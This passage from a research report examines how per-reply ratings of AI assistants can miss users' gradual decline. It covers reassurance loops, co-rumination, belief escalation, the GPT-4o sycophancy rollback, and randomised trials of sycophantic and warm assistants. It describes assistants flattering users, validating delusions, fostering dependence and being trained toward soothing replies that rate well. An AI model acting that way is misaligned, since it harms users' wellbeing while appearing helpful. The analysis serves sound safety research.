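The system works only while clients keep attending. Lambert estimates that clients in routine care attend about four sessions on average, which gives the software three chances to detect a decline. If someone feels worse after the second session and never returns, the system has only two scores, and the second may show no decline. Delgadillo and colleagues included only patients who had at least two individual sessions, and about 24 percent of them dropped out of treatment, with or without feedback. De Jong and colleagues found slightly lower dropout with feedback (21 percent versus 25), but many of the studies didn't separate leaving treatment from leaving the research.

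Few researchers checked on clients after treatment ended. De Jong and colleagues found only four studies with follow-up results, and the combined effect could have been due to chance. A client who coped well while she had weekly sessions but badly once they stopped would count as a success in most of the trials.

A total score can hide a decline in one part of life, even when a client attends every session. The OQ-45 covers symptoms, relationships, work and other roles, and wellbeing. If a client's anxiety falls by 10 points while her relationships worsen by 10, her total doesn't change and no alert appears. Lambert's group mostly relied on the total because some of the separate scales have few items. A general questionnaire can also omit harms such as growing dependence on the therapist or damage to the client's partner. When people start near the top of a scale, their scores have little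 room to rise. The depression questionnaire in the English trial had a maximum score of 27, so a patient who began at 22 or more couldn't show the 6-point rise that counted as reliable deterioration.

Comparing people with a recovery curve can miss harm that affects everyone. Lambert's group built their curves from people in therapy, so the curves show how clients usually do with treatment, not how they would have done without it. If some common feature of therapy made every client's score 5 points worse than it would otherwise have been, the expected scores would also be 5 points worse, and the harm would trigger no alerts. A company that calculated expected progress from its own assistant's users would have the same problem. If most people who discussed a failing relationship with the assistant every night got worse at the same rate as Dana, her decline would count as normal.

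## How harm builds up across replies that each rate well

Ratings of an assistant can miss a user's decline for three reasons. Each reply may do too little harm for anyone to notice, users may be rating something other than how they are doing, or those doing badly may stop rating.

### Small steps, relief and departures

If Dana's distress score rose by 15 points over nine hundred turns, as in the slow decline described earlier, each reply added a sixtieth of a point. She couldn't feel that, but a company has far more data. Suppose raters compare pairs of replies in which one adds a sixtieth of a point more distress than the other. Suppose also that they sense the difference just enough to lower the more harmful reply's score by a sixtieth. By the formula for preference models, they would pick the less harmful reply 50.4 percent of the time instead of 50. A company would need about 110,000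 comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, which is feasible with hundreds of millions of users. Ratings would miss such small harms completely only if raters sensed nothing, or if both replies in every pair did the same harm.

More data doesn't help when the rating measures the wrong thing. For example, a user might rate each session 4.5 out of 5 because it gives her an evening's relief, even though each session also adds half a point to her distress score.

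| Sessions so far | Latest rating | Average rating | Distress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 60 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 65 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 70 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 75 |

Over thirty sessions, her OQ-45 score rises by 15 points, enough to count as reliable deterioration, while the average rating stays the same. It would stay the same even if a million people had this experience. Her ratings are honest, because the sessions do relieve her distress. The ratings could even rise as she gets worse. If a session relieves a tenth of her distress, it takes away 6 points for the evening when she arrives at 60 and 7.5 when she arrives at 75.

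She may also use the assistant more often as she gets worse, so her ratings make up a larger share of the company's data. If nine other users have two sessions each and rate them all 4, her thirty ratings raise the overall average from 4.0 to 4.3.

People who leave can distort the average too. Suppose an assistant harms 100 of its 1,000 users. Those 100 would rate it 2, and the other 900 would rate it 4.5. If everyone answers, the average is 4.25. If 90 of the 100 give up on the assistant and never rate it, the average rises to 4.47, so a change that drove those users away without helping them would look like an improvement. Dana keeps coming back, so her ratings aren't lost this way, but rating is optional, and someone like her could stop rating replies long before she stopped using the assistant.

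### Six ways it could happen

Researchers and clinicians have suggested several ways a user could slowly become worse off while rating each reply well. In all of them, she gets something she wants.

| Process | What the user brings | What the assistant does | Why the reply rates well | What accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reassurance | A fear, and a wish to hear that it is unfounded | Answers at once, as often as she asks | The fear subsides | The urge to ask again |
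| Co-rumination | A problem she keeps going over | Goes over it with her and suggests new angles | She feels understood | Time spent dwelling on the problem |
| One-sided validation | Her account of a quarrel | Accepts it and supports her | She feels vindicated | A fixed view of the other person |
| Belief escalation | A suspicion | Treats it as plausible and adds to it | The reply seems perceptive | Confidence in something false |
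| Handing over decisions | A choice that worries her | Chooses for her | The worry ends | Doubt about her own judgment |
| Displacement | Loneliness, or a wish not to burden anyone | Keeps her company at any hour | She feels less alone | Lost contact with other people |

The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and most of it comes from research on people helping people.

### Reassurance that wears off

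Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, followed 60 hospital patients after a doctor examined their stomachs with a camera and told them that nothing was seriously wrong. Their worry fell markedly straight away. Among patients who were very anxious about their health in general, it had risen again by the next day and was still at that higher level a year later. Patients with medium health anxiety mostly stayed reassured.

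If the clinic had asked patients for ratings as they left, everyone would probably have given it a good one. The anxious patients' worry did come back, but that alone doesn't mean they ended up worse off than before. If reassurance does harm, it is probably because it is repeated.

The clearest example is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have intrusive fears (obsessions) and do things (compulsions) to relieve them. A man who fears he has left the gas on may ask his wife about it every night. When she says it is off, he feels better and learns that asking works, but not that he could have gone to bed without asking.

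Researchers surveyed 153 people with OCD and 50 with panic disorder. Both groups said that reassurance relieved them briefly, but then the discomfort and the urge to ask returned. Healthy people reported no significant return. Anxiety returned most strongly in the people who sought the most reassurance. This fits the idea of a cycle in which reassurance leads to more asking, but people whose fears return more strongly would also have more reason to ask.

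Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain how reassurance could undo the standard treatment for OCD. In exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. They expect a disaster, stay uncertain, and find that it doesn't come. Reassurance partway through ends the uncertainty before they can learn this. When relatives answer patients' repeated questions, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. Worse symptoms may also lead relatives to answer more, since relatives of more distressed patients are probably under more pressure to do so.

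Relatives eventually get tired or refuse, but an assistant answers at any hour, and a user can rephrase the question until the answer fits her exact fear. Zaboski and colleagues think a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would have the same effect, so they don't see the machine itself as the problem. They acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with this kind of learning.

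Reports so far are mostly anecdotal. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions that involved AI, such as asking ChatGPT for reassurance or confessing to it. Several asked how to stop. One had felt more anxious since starting and wondered whether ChatGPT was the cause, while another said that reassurance from AI always ended the spiral. A third wrote that ChatGPT had stopped answering such questions. The posters chose to write about AI on an OCD forum, and nobody measured their symptoms, so the posts can't establish how often the habit does harm.

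Unlike Dana, many of the posters also knew that the habit was bad for them. They might have rated every answer as helpful but the assistant as harmful overall. A company that collected only per-turn ratings would have missed the second opinion.

A model judge can miss this too. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested models on an invented teacher who had found a lump near her collarbone and already had a doctor's appointment. She wanted comfort rather than advice, and wrote that reassurance helped for "maybe twelve minutes". The judges scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 9.0 for holding back advice, and its successor GPT-5 at 4.5. GPT-4.1 had warmly offered to keep repeating kind and true things with her, as she had asked. If each reply helped for only twelve minutes, though, she would need five an hour, and a score for holding back advice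 doesn't measure that.

Some people may need less reassurance as they learn more. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is a researcher's study of their own three years of asking ChatGPT about panic attacks. An answer could calm the researcher and still leave them wanting to check again. Yet they remember gradually moving from searching for serious illnesses to recognising familiar symptoms and getting on with the day. We can't tell from one person's memory what ChatGPT contributed. But an explanation that people can use next time could work differently from a simple "you're fine".

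Looking things up does not always bring relief. *Position* (2025) cites a study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt better. Ratings might reveal that kind of harm, because the user feels worse right away.

An assistant that refused to reassure anyone could also do harm. The researchers who surveyed people with OCD warned against simply telling them and their families to stop seeking or giving reassurance, because it may be the only relief available to someone without treatment.

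### Going over the problem together

Co-rumination means two people talking about a problem excessively. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* describes friends who rehash problems, speculate about them, encourage each other to keep talking and dwell on how bad they feel, which sounds a lot like Dana's evenings. Co-rumination is a plausible candidate for this kind of harm because research summarised in the paper has linked it both to closer friendships and to more symptoms of depression and anxiety later, so a teenager could sincerely value the talks that were making her worse.

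The evidence doesn't clearly show that the talks make people worse. *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* found that teenagers who co-ruminated more were more depressed, even after allowing for their earlier distress. Support from a best friend was linked just as strongly to being less depressed (standardised coefficients of 0.17 for co-rumination and −0.17 for support). But the researchers compared co-rumination with distress measured at the same time, so the teenagers may have talked more because they were already feeling worse.

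*More benefits than costs* (2025) followed 510 Dutch adolescents over four rounds of questionnaires. Those who generally co-ruminated more than others were also more depressed. But when adolescents co-ruminated more than they usually did, they weren't more depressed at that round or the next. The second comparison is more relevant to Dana, who wants to know whether she would feel better if she talked less. The first might just reflect that some people are prone to both low mood and long talks about it.

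Some evidence even points to a benefit. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 adolescents and asked about co-rumination with friends they talked to online. Social anxiety predicted later depression, but co-rumination weakened that link among the more socially anxious. Typing to an online friend resembles using an assistant more than talking to a schoolmate does.

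Researchers have proposed that harm builds up this way with assistants, but they have not shown it. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, suggests that the conversations may encourage over-analysis because the user sets the pace, whereas a therapist can slow things down or change the subject. One participant valued the way the model "dissects my thoughts and makes me understand them". That could describe useful reflection or the start of harmful over-analysis, and a reader couldn't tell which from a single reply.

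A friend will want to spend half the evening talking about her own problems. Dana never has to listen to the assistant's troubles, so all nine hundred turns can be about Dana's own.

### Taking the user's side

A good therapist sometimes disagrees with a client and repairs the relationship afterwards. *A Conditional Companion* contrasts this with the unchanging acceptance that language models offer. Human helpers can also hear from people other than the client. Once Lambert's therapist realised what was behind the talk of wedding dresses, he could suggest a session with the client's parents.

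Most of this evidence is about what good helpers do, and it is weaker than the evidence on reassurance. It doesn't establish that a friend who always takes your side will damage your relationships. The evidence on assistants is more direct. Experimenters have found that flattering replies make people less willing to repair a conflict.

An assistant can give Dana a distorted picture of her relationship even if it isn't sycophantic. She describes the quarrel but not the breakfast her partner made, because nothing about the breakfast needs discussing. An assistant that reasoned perfectly from her messages would still conclude that the relationship consisted mostly of quarrels. Memory of earlier conversations could make this worse. By the thirtieth night the assistant may have thirty accounts of the partner's behaviour, all from Dana, and any pattern it finds in them could result from what she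 chose to report.

Each reply could still be a fair response to what Dana wrote that night. A rater who checked it against her message would find nothing wrong, and Dana would feel that someone finally understood her.

### How two speakers can escalate a belief

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot could take the place of one of them. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree and adapts to the conversation, treats it as plausible. The user becomes more confident in the suspicion and writes a more suspicious message, which shapes the next reply. The researchers expect people with psychosis to be more vulnerable because they tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence and often have fewer people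 to question them.

The team tested this in 300 simulated conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both sides. Each began with a worker who hadn't been asked to lunch and wondered whether colleagues were excluding them. The team paired each of five user profiles with each of six chatbot profiles and ran ten conversations per pairing, each ten utterances long. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every utterance from 1 to 10. Each speaker's paranoia rating predicted the other's in the next utterance, with a coefficient of 0.524 from user to chatbot and 0.365 from chatbot to user.

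These two numbers indicate how strong the loop is. When the user becomes more paranoid, the share of the rise that comes back to her through the chatbot is:

0.524 × 0.365 ≈ 0.19

About a fifth of any added suspicion returns after one exchange, then a fifth of that after the next, so the effect would soon fade if nothing else sustained it. The conversation could escalate without limit only if the speakers' suspicions also persisted strongly on their own. A person who already broods between messages might have suspicions that persist this way.

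The simulation can't establish that real assistants behave this way, because the researchers instructed the chatbots to adopt styles meant to imitate what long use might produce. It also didn't change any real person's beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say it is unclear how common the process is.

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) paired six AI agents with simulated patients who had alcohol problems. In 369 sessions, they found cases of agents validating a patient's delusions. They argue that harm in therapy usually builds up over many turns and rarely comes from one openly toxic response.

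*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a real patient, a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot conversations included replies that appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. A substance had brought on the psychosis, so the chatbot may not have caused it, but it could have made him harder to treat. Two of the researchers on the Dohnány paper, who work in British mental health clinics, say they have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

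Belief escalation has happened alongside the use of assistants, and simulations support a possible mechanism, but nobody has yet measured how much assistants add to delusions that would have developed anyway. Unlike the other processes, belief escalation sometimes causes harm that a careful reader can see in the text. A reply that endorses a conspiracy at turn 80 looks wrong to an outsider, even if the user rates it highly and it seems only slightly bolder than the one at turn 79.

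### Decisions and other people

Relatives of people with OCD often reassure them and make decisions for them, and clinicians regard both as accommodations that tend to make the disorder worse. In Barkhuff's sample, a 23-year-old used ChatGPT for decisions as large as what to study, and explained that the alternative was to keep asking their parents. Another person first used it for homework and ended up asking it what to wear and what to eat.

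Each decision an assistant makes for a user is convenient, but over time she may lose practice and come to trust herself less. That may be true of people with a disorder that centres on doubt. For everyone else it's a guess, and people often hand over decisions to accountants and satnavs without harm. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that many studies treat dependence on chatbots as a behavioural addiction, although addiction to social chatbots isn't an official diagnosis. Whether a user can still decide when the assistant isn't available is a better test of dependence than how often she asks it, because frequent use can also be sensible delegation.

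Displacement could follow from any of the other processes. One of Barkhuff's posters had stopped pestering friends with OCD questions and was sending them to ChatGPT instead, and thought the friends took this to mean the poster was better. The friends could no longer tell from the questions that something was wrong, and the poster was no longer asking people who might have refused to answer. Dana stopped ringing her sister, who had heard all this before and could have told her so in the first week.

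*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes chatbot users who sleep badly, withdraw from people and narrow their attention to the chatbot, even when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe. Patients who withdraw lose the people most likely to notice a decline, and the study of best-friend support linked that support to less distress. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on a research paper that found both short-term reductions in loneliness and addiction-like attachment.

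It is hard to tell whether using an assistant isolates people or whether isolated people turn to assistants. Participants in *A Conditional Companion* said they turned to language models late at night, while waiting for professional care, or when they had already withdrawn. An assistant that keeps someone company at such times may not be replacing anyone. It displaces human contact only if the user would otherwise have called a friend, and a transcript doesn't show whether they would have.

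### How training can strengthen these processes

A tendency to prefer the reply that feels better now is enough to produce any of the six processes, even if the company doesn't want its users to get worse. Training can then make that tendency much stronger.

Suppose an anxious user could receive either a reply that soothes her or one that suggests waiting an hour before she checks again. If judges prefer the soothing reply 65 percent of the time, the preference model scores it about 0.62 higher. Training doesn't then produce an assistant that soothes 65 percent of the time. In a common form of reinforcement learning, engineers reward high scores and penalise the assistant for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is:

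odds of soothing after training = odds before × e^(score gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and the assistant soothed half the time to begin with, a mild preference among judges raises the odds of soothing to about 22 to 1, so the assistant soothes 96 percent of the time.

Other rewards can counteract this. If the main reward, which reflects the company's written rules, is 0.8 lower for the soothing reply than for the alternative, the outcome depends heavily on that reward's weight.

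| Weight of the main reward | Combined score gap | Replies that soothe |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.18 | 29% |
| Half | +0.22 | 75% |
| None | +0.62 | 96% |

Training on users' thumbs-up ratings rewards relief more directly than training on paid raters' scores does. A user who is relieved by the suggestion to wait before having a lump checked can press thumbs-up within seconds. A paid rater reading the same reply might think the suggestion was wise, but wouldn't feel her relief.

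### The GPT-4o update

The numbers in the table are invented, but OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o follows the same pattern. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings and weakened the main reward. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

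According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These behaviours closely match belief escalation, one-sided validation, bad decisions and co-rumination. OpenAI didn't report whether any user's condition worsened.

The update had passed automated tests, including tests of behaviour, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but hadn't made this research part of that process. The hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, because some of the experts among them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

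OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on a Thursday. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. OpenAI could act this quickly because the change was abrupt and people could see it in the replies. A slow decline would not have appeared in anyone's distress score within four days. If GPT-4o had always been slightly too soothing, the new version wouldn't have stood out.

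OpenAI promised afterwards to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try models early in return for direct feedback. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. This last change addresses the mistake most directly, since in April OpenAI had given the user trials more weight than its testers' judgment.

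The company also said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help when people come to regret a reply, such as advice to send an angry message. It would help less when satisfaction lasts. In the relief example, the user is as satisfied on the thirtieth night as on the first, and most of the men from the Cambridge-Somerville study were still satisfied after thirty years.

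OpenAI planned more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. This could let users who dislike flattery reduce it, but also let users who want agreement ask for more. Dohnány and colleagues expect personalisation to increase the risk of belief escalation. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

It is hard to say how much better current models are. OpenAI's compliance scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Thinking suggest progress, but they cover its whole specification, not just sycophancy. The scores for the teacher with the lump compare how well two older models held back advice, which is a different quality. Neither comparison ranks the models people were using at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

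Even a good ranking would go out of date quickly. Zaboski and colleagues point out that companies can change a product's behaviour without notice, so two patients who used the same assistant in the same month may have had quite different conversations. Dana used her assistant nightly for two months and might have talked to several versions of it.

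## What controlled trials found about ratings and later effects

In 2025 and 2026, several teams published randomised trials of how assistants affect their users. Most teams also asked participants what they thought of the conversations.

Three papers report trials that varied how the assistant behaved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that endorsed what someone had done in a dispute with replies that criticised it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were given a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant, for three weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied people who talked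 for four weeks to a model that had been made warmer or colder.

Other trials changed what people talked about, how they talked, or what the assistant knew about them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared text with voice, and personal topics with impersonal ones. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared advice on personal problems with a chat about hobbies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that were given information about the user's life with assistants that weren't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika, a companion chatbot, with word games.

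| Trial | People and length | What the groups had | How people rated it | What happened to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people, one reply or one conversation | Endorsing or critical replies | Endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality | 10–28% less willing to repair a conflict after endorsement |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | A sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none | Sycophantic sessions more helpful | Satisfaction with social contact 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic assistant, 5.70 with the neutral one; same time spent with others |
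| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | A warmer or colder model | Warmer models no more helpful, but more likeable and engaging | More attachment to warmer models; no difference in emotional or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | No rating among the main measures | Slightly more loneliness with personal topics than with free ones |
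| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 people, one conversation, follow-up after two to three weeks | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | Advice felt equally beneficial in both groups | No difference in wellbeing at follow-up |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five days | An assistant with or without personal information | Usefulness rose equally in all groups | Less comfort asking people for advice in two of the three groups |
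| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, three weeks | Replika or word games | Similar perceived effect on relationships | No difference in loneliness or social health |

### Replies that endorse what someone did

Cheng's team ran two experiments with written disputes, involving 1,605 people. Each participant imagined being someone whose behaviour Reddit users had judged wrong in a vote, but did not know about the vote. The participant then read one reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the voters. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant for eight turns.

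The endorsing assistant in the third experiment sided with the user about as often as commercial products do. When the team gave 11 models disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

After the live conversations, people with the endorsing assistant rated its responses about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than people with the critical one did. They also felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the conflict. In the written disputes, the effect on willingness was two to three times as large. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

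Only the experiments with written disputes collected ratings of individual replies, because each participant read one reply and judged it. They show that a reply can be rated higher and still leave people less willing to make peace. But participants reported their willingness immediately after reading, so the results don't show whether they later apologised or how their relationships fared.

Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. In the written disputes, strangers had agreed that the person was wrong, but in the live conversations people described their own conflicts, and some of those people were presumably in the right. Someone who has spent years apologising to a bullying partner might be better off apologising less.

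A larger problem is that these experiments had no neutral assistant. The half-point gap could mean that endorsement made people less willing to repair the conflict, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

Ibrahim's team later made the missing comparison, though with different measures. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with a neutral assistant. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which was about willingness to apologise, but it suggests that criticism may have produced part of the gap. If so, removing the flattery from Dana's assistant would help her less than the headline figures imply, unless the assistant also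 started to disagree with her.

In one of the written experiments, Cheng's team told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated its replies lower, but endorsement changed people's judgment about as much in both groups. People who had received endorsement were also about 13 percent more inclined to return with similar questions.

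### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

In the longest test of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss a personal matter with their assigned assistant four times a week. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns, and the assistant kept no memory of earlier ones. All three assistants were GPT-4o with different instructions. For the neutral one, the researchers ran each reply through the model again to remove any approving language.

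Participants chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had written so that agreeing with the user could do harm. In each, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

After each session, people who used the sycophantic assistant rated the conversation more helpful than people who used the other assistants did. They also felt better and more understood, and were more inclined to act on the advice. The sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, while the other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

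People with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral assistant, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the assistants had the same effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

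The researchers think that being understood so easily by an assistant makes friends and family seem less understanding. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the assistant. For people who used the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. In the statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not the size of the gap. Someone who had a bad week with friends would probably feel less understood by them and less satisfied, whatever the assistant did.

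There is reason to be cautious about the satisfaction result, which was not one of the four main outcomes the team named in advance. Three of those outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups: how understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above the average person. The fourth did differ significantly, as people with the sycophantic assistant came to prefer it for advice almost as much as they preferred close friends and family.

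Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, meaning that the team had planned to collect it but hadn't made a main prediction about it. Testing many outcomes makes chance findings more likely. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent test is about 40 percent. The team corrected for multiple comparisons within each set of related tests, but not across every outcome in the study. Another team would need to repeat the finding before anyone could be confident of it.

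It is also unclear whether the sycophantic assistant lowered people's social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The trial included people with no assistant, but the researchers measured social satisfaction in surveys during the trial, and this group filled in surveys only at the beginning and end. On emotional wellbeing, the outcome closest to what the OQ-45 measures, the sycophantic group did no worse than the neutral or challenging groups.

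In a separate experiment, the team let 500 people try all three assistants without labels and choose one to continue with. 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, but they said it understood them best. A preference model trained on such choices would learn to favour agreement.

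### Warmth and attachment

Kirk and colleagues studied assistants that try to bond with people. In Llama 3.1, a model that outsiders can modify internally, they found a pattern of internal activity that went with joking, describing feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

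After each conversation, people rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. They found the warmer versions only 0.2 points more helpful than the colder ones, which could easily be chance, but 5 points more likeable and 7 points more engaging. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A company that compared the two versions in a single session would overestimate how much more people would enjoy the warmer one a month later.

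Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. At the end of the month, their emotional health was the same as that of people with the colder versions. The uncertainty range was 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, so any average effect must have been very small.

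The topic did make a slight difference, and this time the ratings agreed with the outcomes. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. They also rated their conversations about 4 points less helpful on average, and this gap grew over the month. A company that tracked the same users' ratings for a month would have had a weak sign of the worse outcome, although people may also have found politics more useful because there were facts to learn.

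The emotional conversations may not have harmed anyone. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had one conversation at the start of the month. People who discussed emotional matters all month ended up about as well as this group, and people who discussed politics ended up slightly better. The team didn't randomise people between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Dana might have missed a small benefit from talking about something else, rather than been made worse by her conversations.

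Kirk's team also looked for people who came to want the model more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. They found this pattern in 23 percent of participants. They estimated that giving people a warmer version instead of a colder one would lead one additional person in every 23 to show the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. For warm models and emotional topics together, they estimated one additional person in every 11.

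Those numbers are less alarming than the pattern's name. The researchers judged wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 68 percent of participants came to want the model more, and 41 percent came to like it less. If the two changes were independent, 28 percent would have shown both (0.68 × 0.41), which is more than the 23 percent who did. The pattern also includes no measure of health, so someone could like the model less by the fourth week, feel a little sad about saying goodbye and still be well.

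### Topics, advice and personal information

Fang's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. By the end, people were slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time with others. The researchers warned that they couldn't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every group had used it and the holidays or time of year might have been responsible.

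The randomised comparisons were more informative, but the differences were tiny. People who had to discuss personal matters ended up a little lonelier and a little less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who could discuss whatever they liked. People using voice were slightly less lonely than people using text, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person talked.

A stronger pattern appeared among the heaviest users, who were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on ChatGPT. But the researchers didn't decide how long anyone talked to it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could still have led someone to talk to ChatGPT for longer.

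In Luettgau's trial, participants talked with GPT-4o for twenty minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. In the comparison group, where people had talked about hobbies, 60 percent said they had followed some suggestion.

The researchers then asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Unlike a thumbs-up, this rating came after people had had time to try the advice. Those who had followed it rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. But the same was true of hobby suggestions, and at follow-up, people who had discussed a problem had about the same wellbeing as people who had discussed hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group had felt slightly worse than the hobby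 group.

Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people who got worse, as psychotherapy researchers do. On very short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, roughly 6 to 8 percent had deteriorated. The rate was similar in every group, so about that many people apparently deteriorate anyway, or at least after talking to GPT-4o about something harmless.

However, only about one participant in nine, some 250 people, was in the hobby group. With a group that small and a 7 percent deterioration rate, the comparison could have missed a difference of around 3 percentage points. The researchers also used a second model to check GPT-4o's replies and replace any that looked harmful before participants saw them. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore tested a slightly safer product than the one people were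 using at home.

Akbulut's team at Google DeepMind had people seek relationship advice from an AI assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One assistant had no information about the user, one received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire. During the study, people in all three groups came to rate their assistant as more useful and competent, and to feel closer to it. Personal information made no difference to any of these ratings.

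The information an assistant had about its user may have affected how comfortable people felt asking others for advice. Participants whose assistant had no information about them, or had memory, became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. Those whose assistant had a questionnaire profile didn't show the same drop. The researchers suggest that an assistant with a ready-made profile feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend, but that is a guess. Because every group used an assistant, they also couldn't tell whether five days of questions about advice would have changed people's answers anyway. Usefulness ratings rose at the same pace in all three groups, so nobody could have used them to tell the assistants apart on this point.

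In a two-day pilot study of 119 people for this trial, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, which might be one of the processes harming Dana. The researchers rewrote the model's instructions to prevent this before the main trial began. That was the right thing to do for the participants, but it means the published results describe an assistant without this fault.

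### Companions and therapy chatbots

Guingrich and Graziano asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. At the end, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which includes feeling part of a community.

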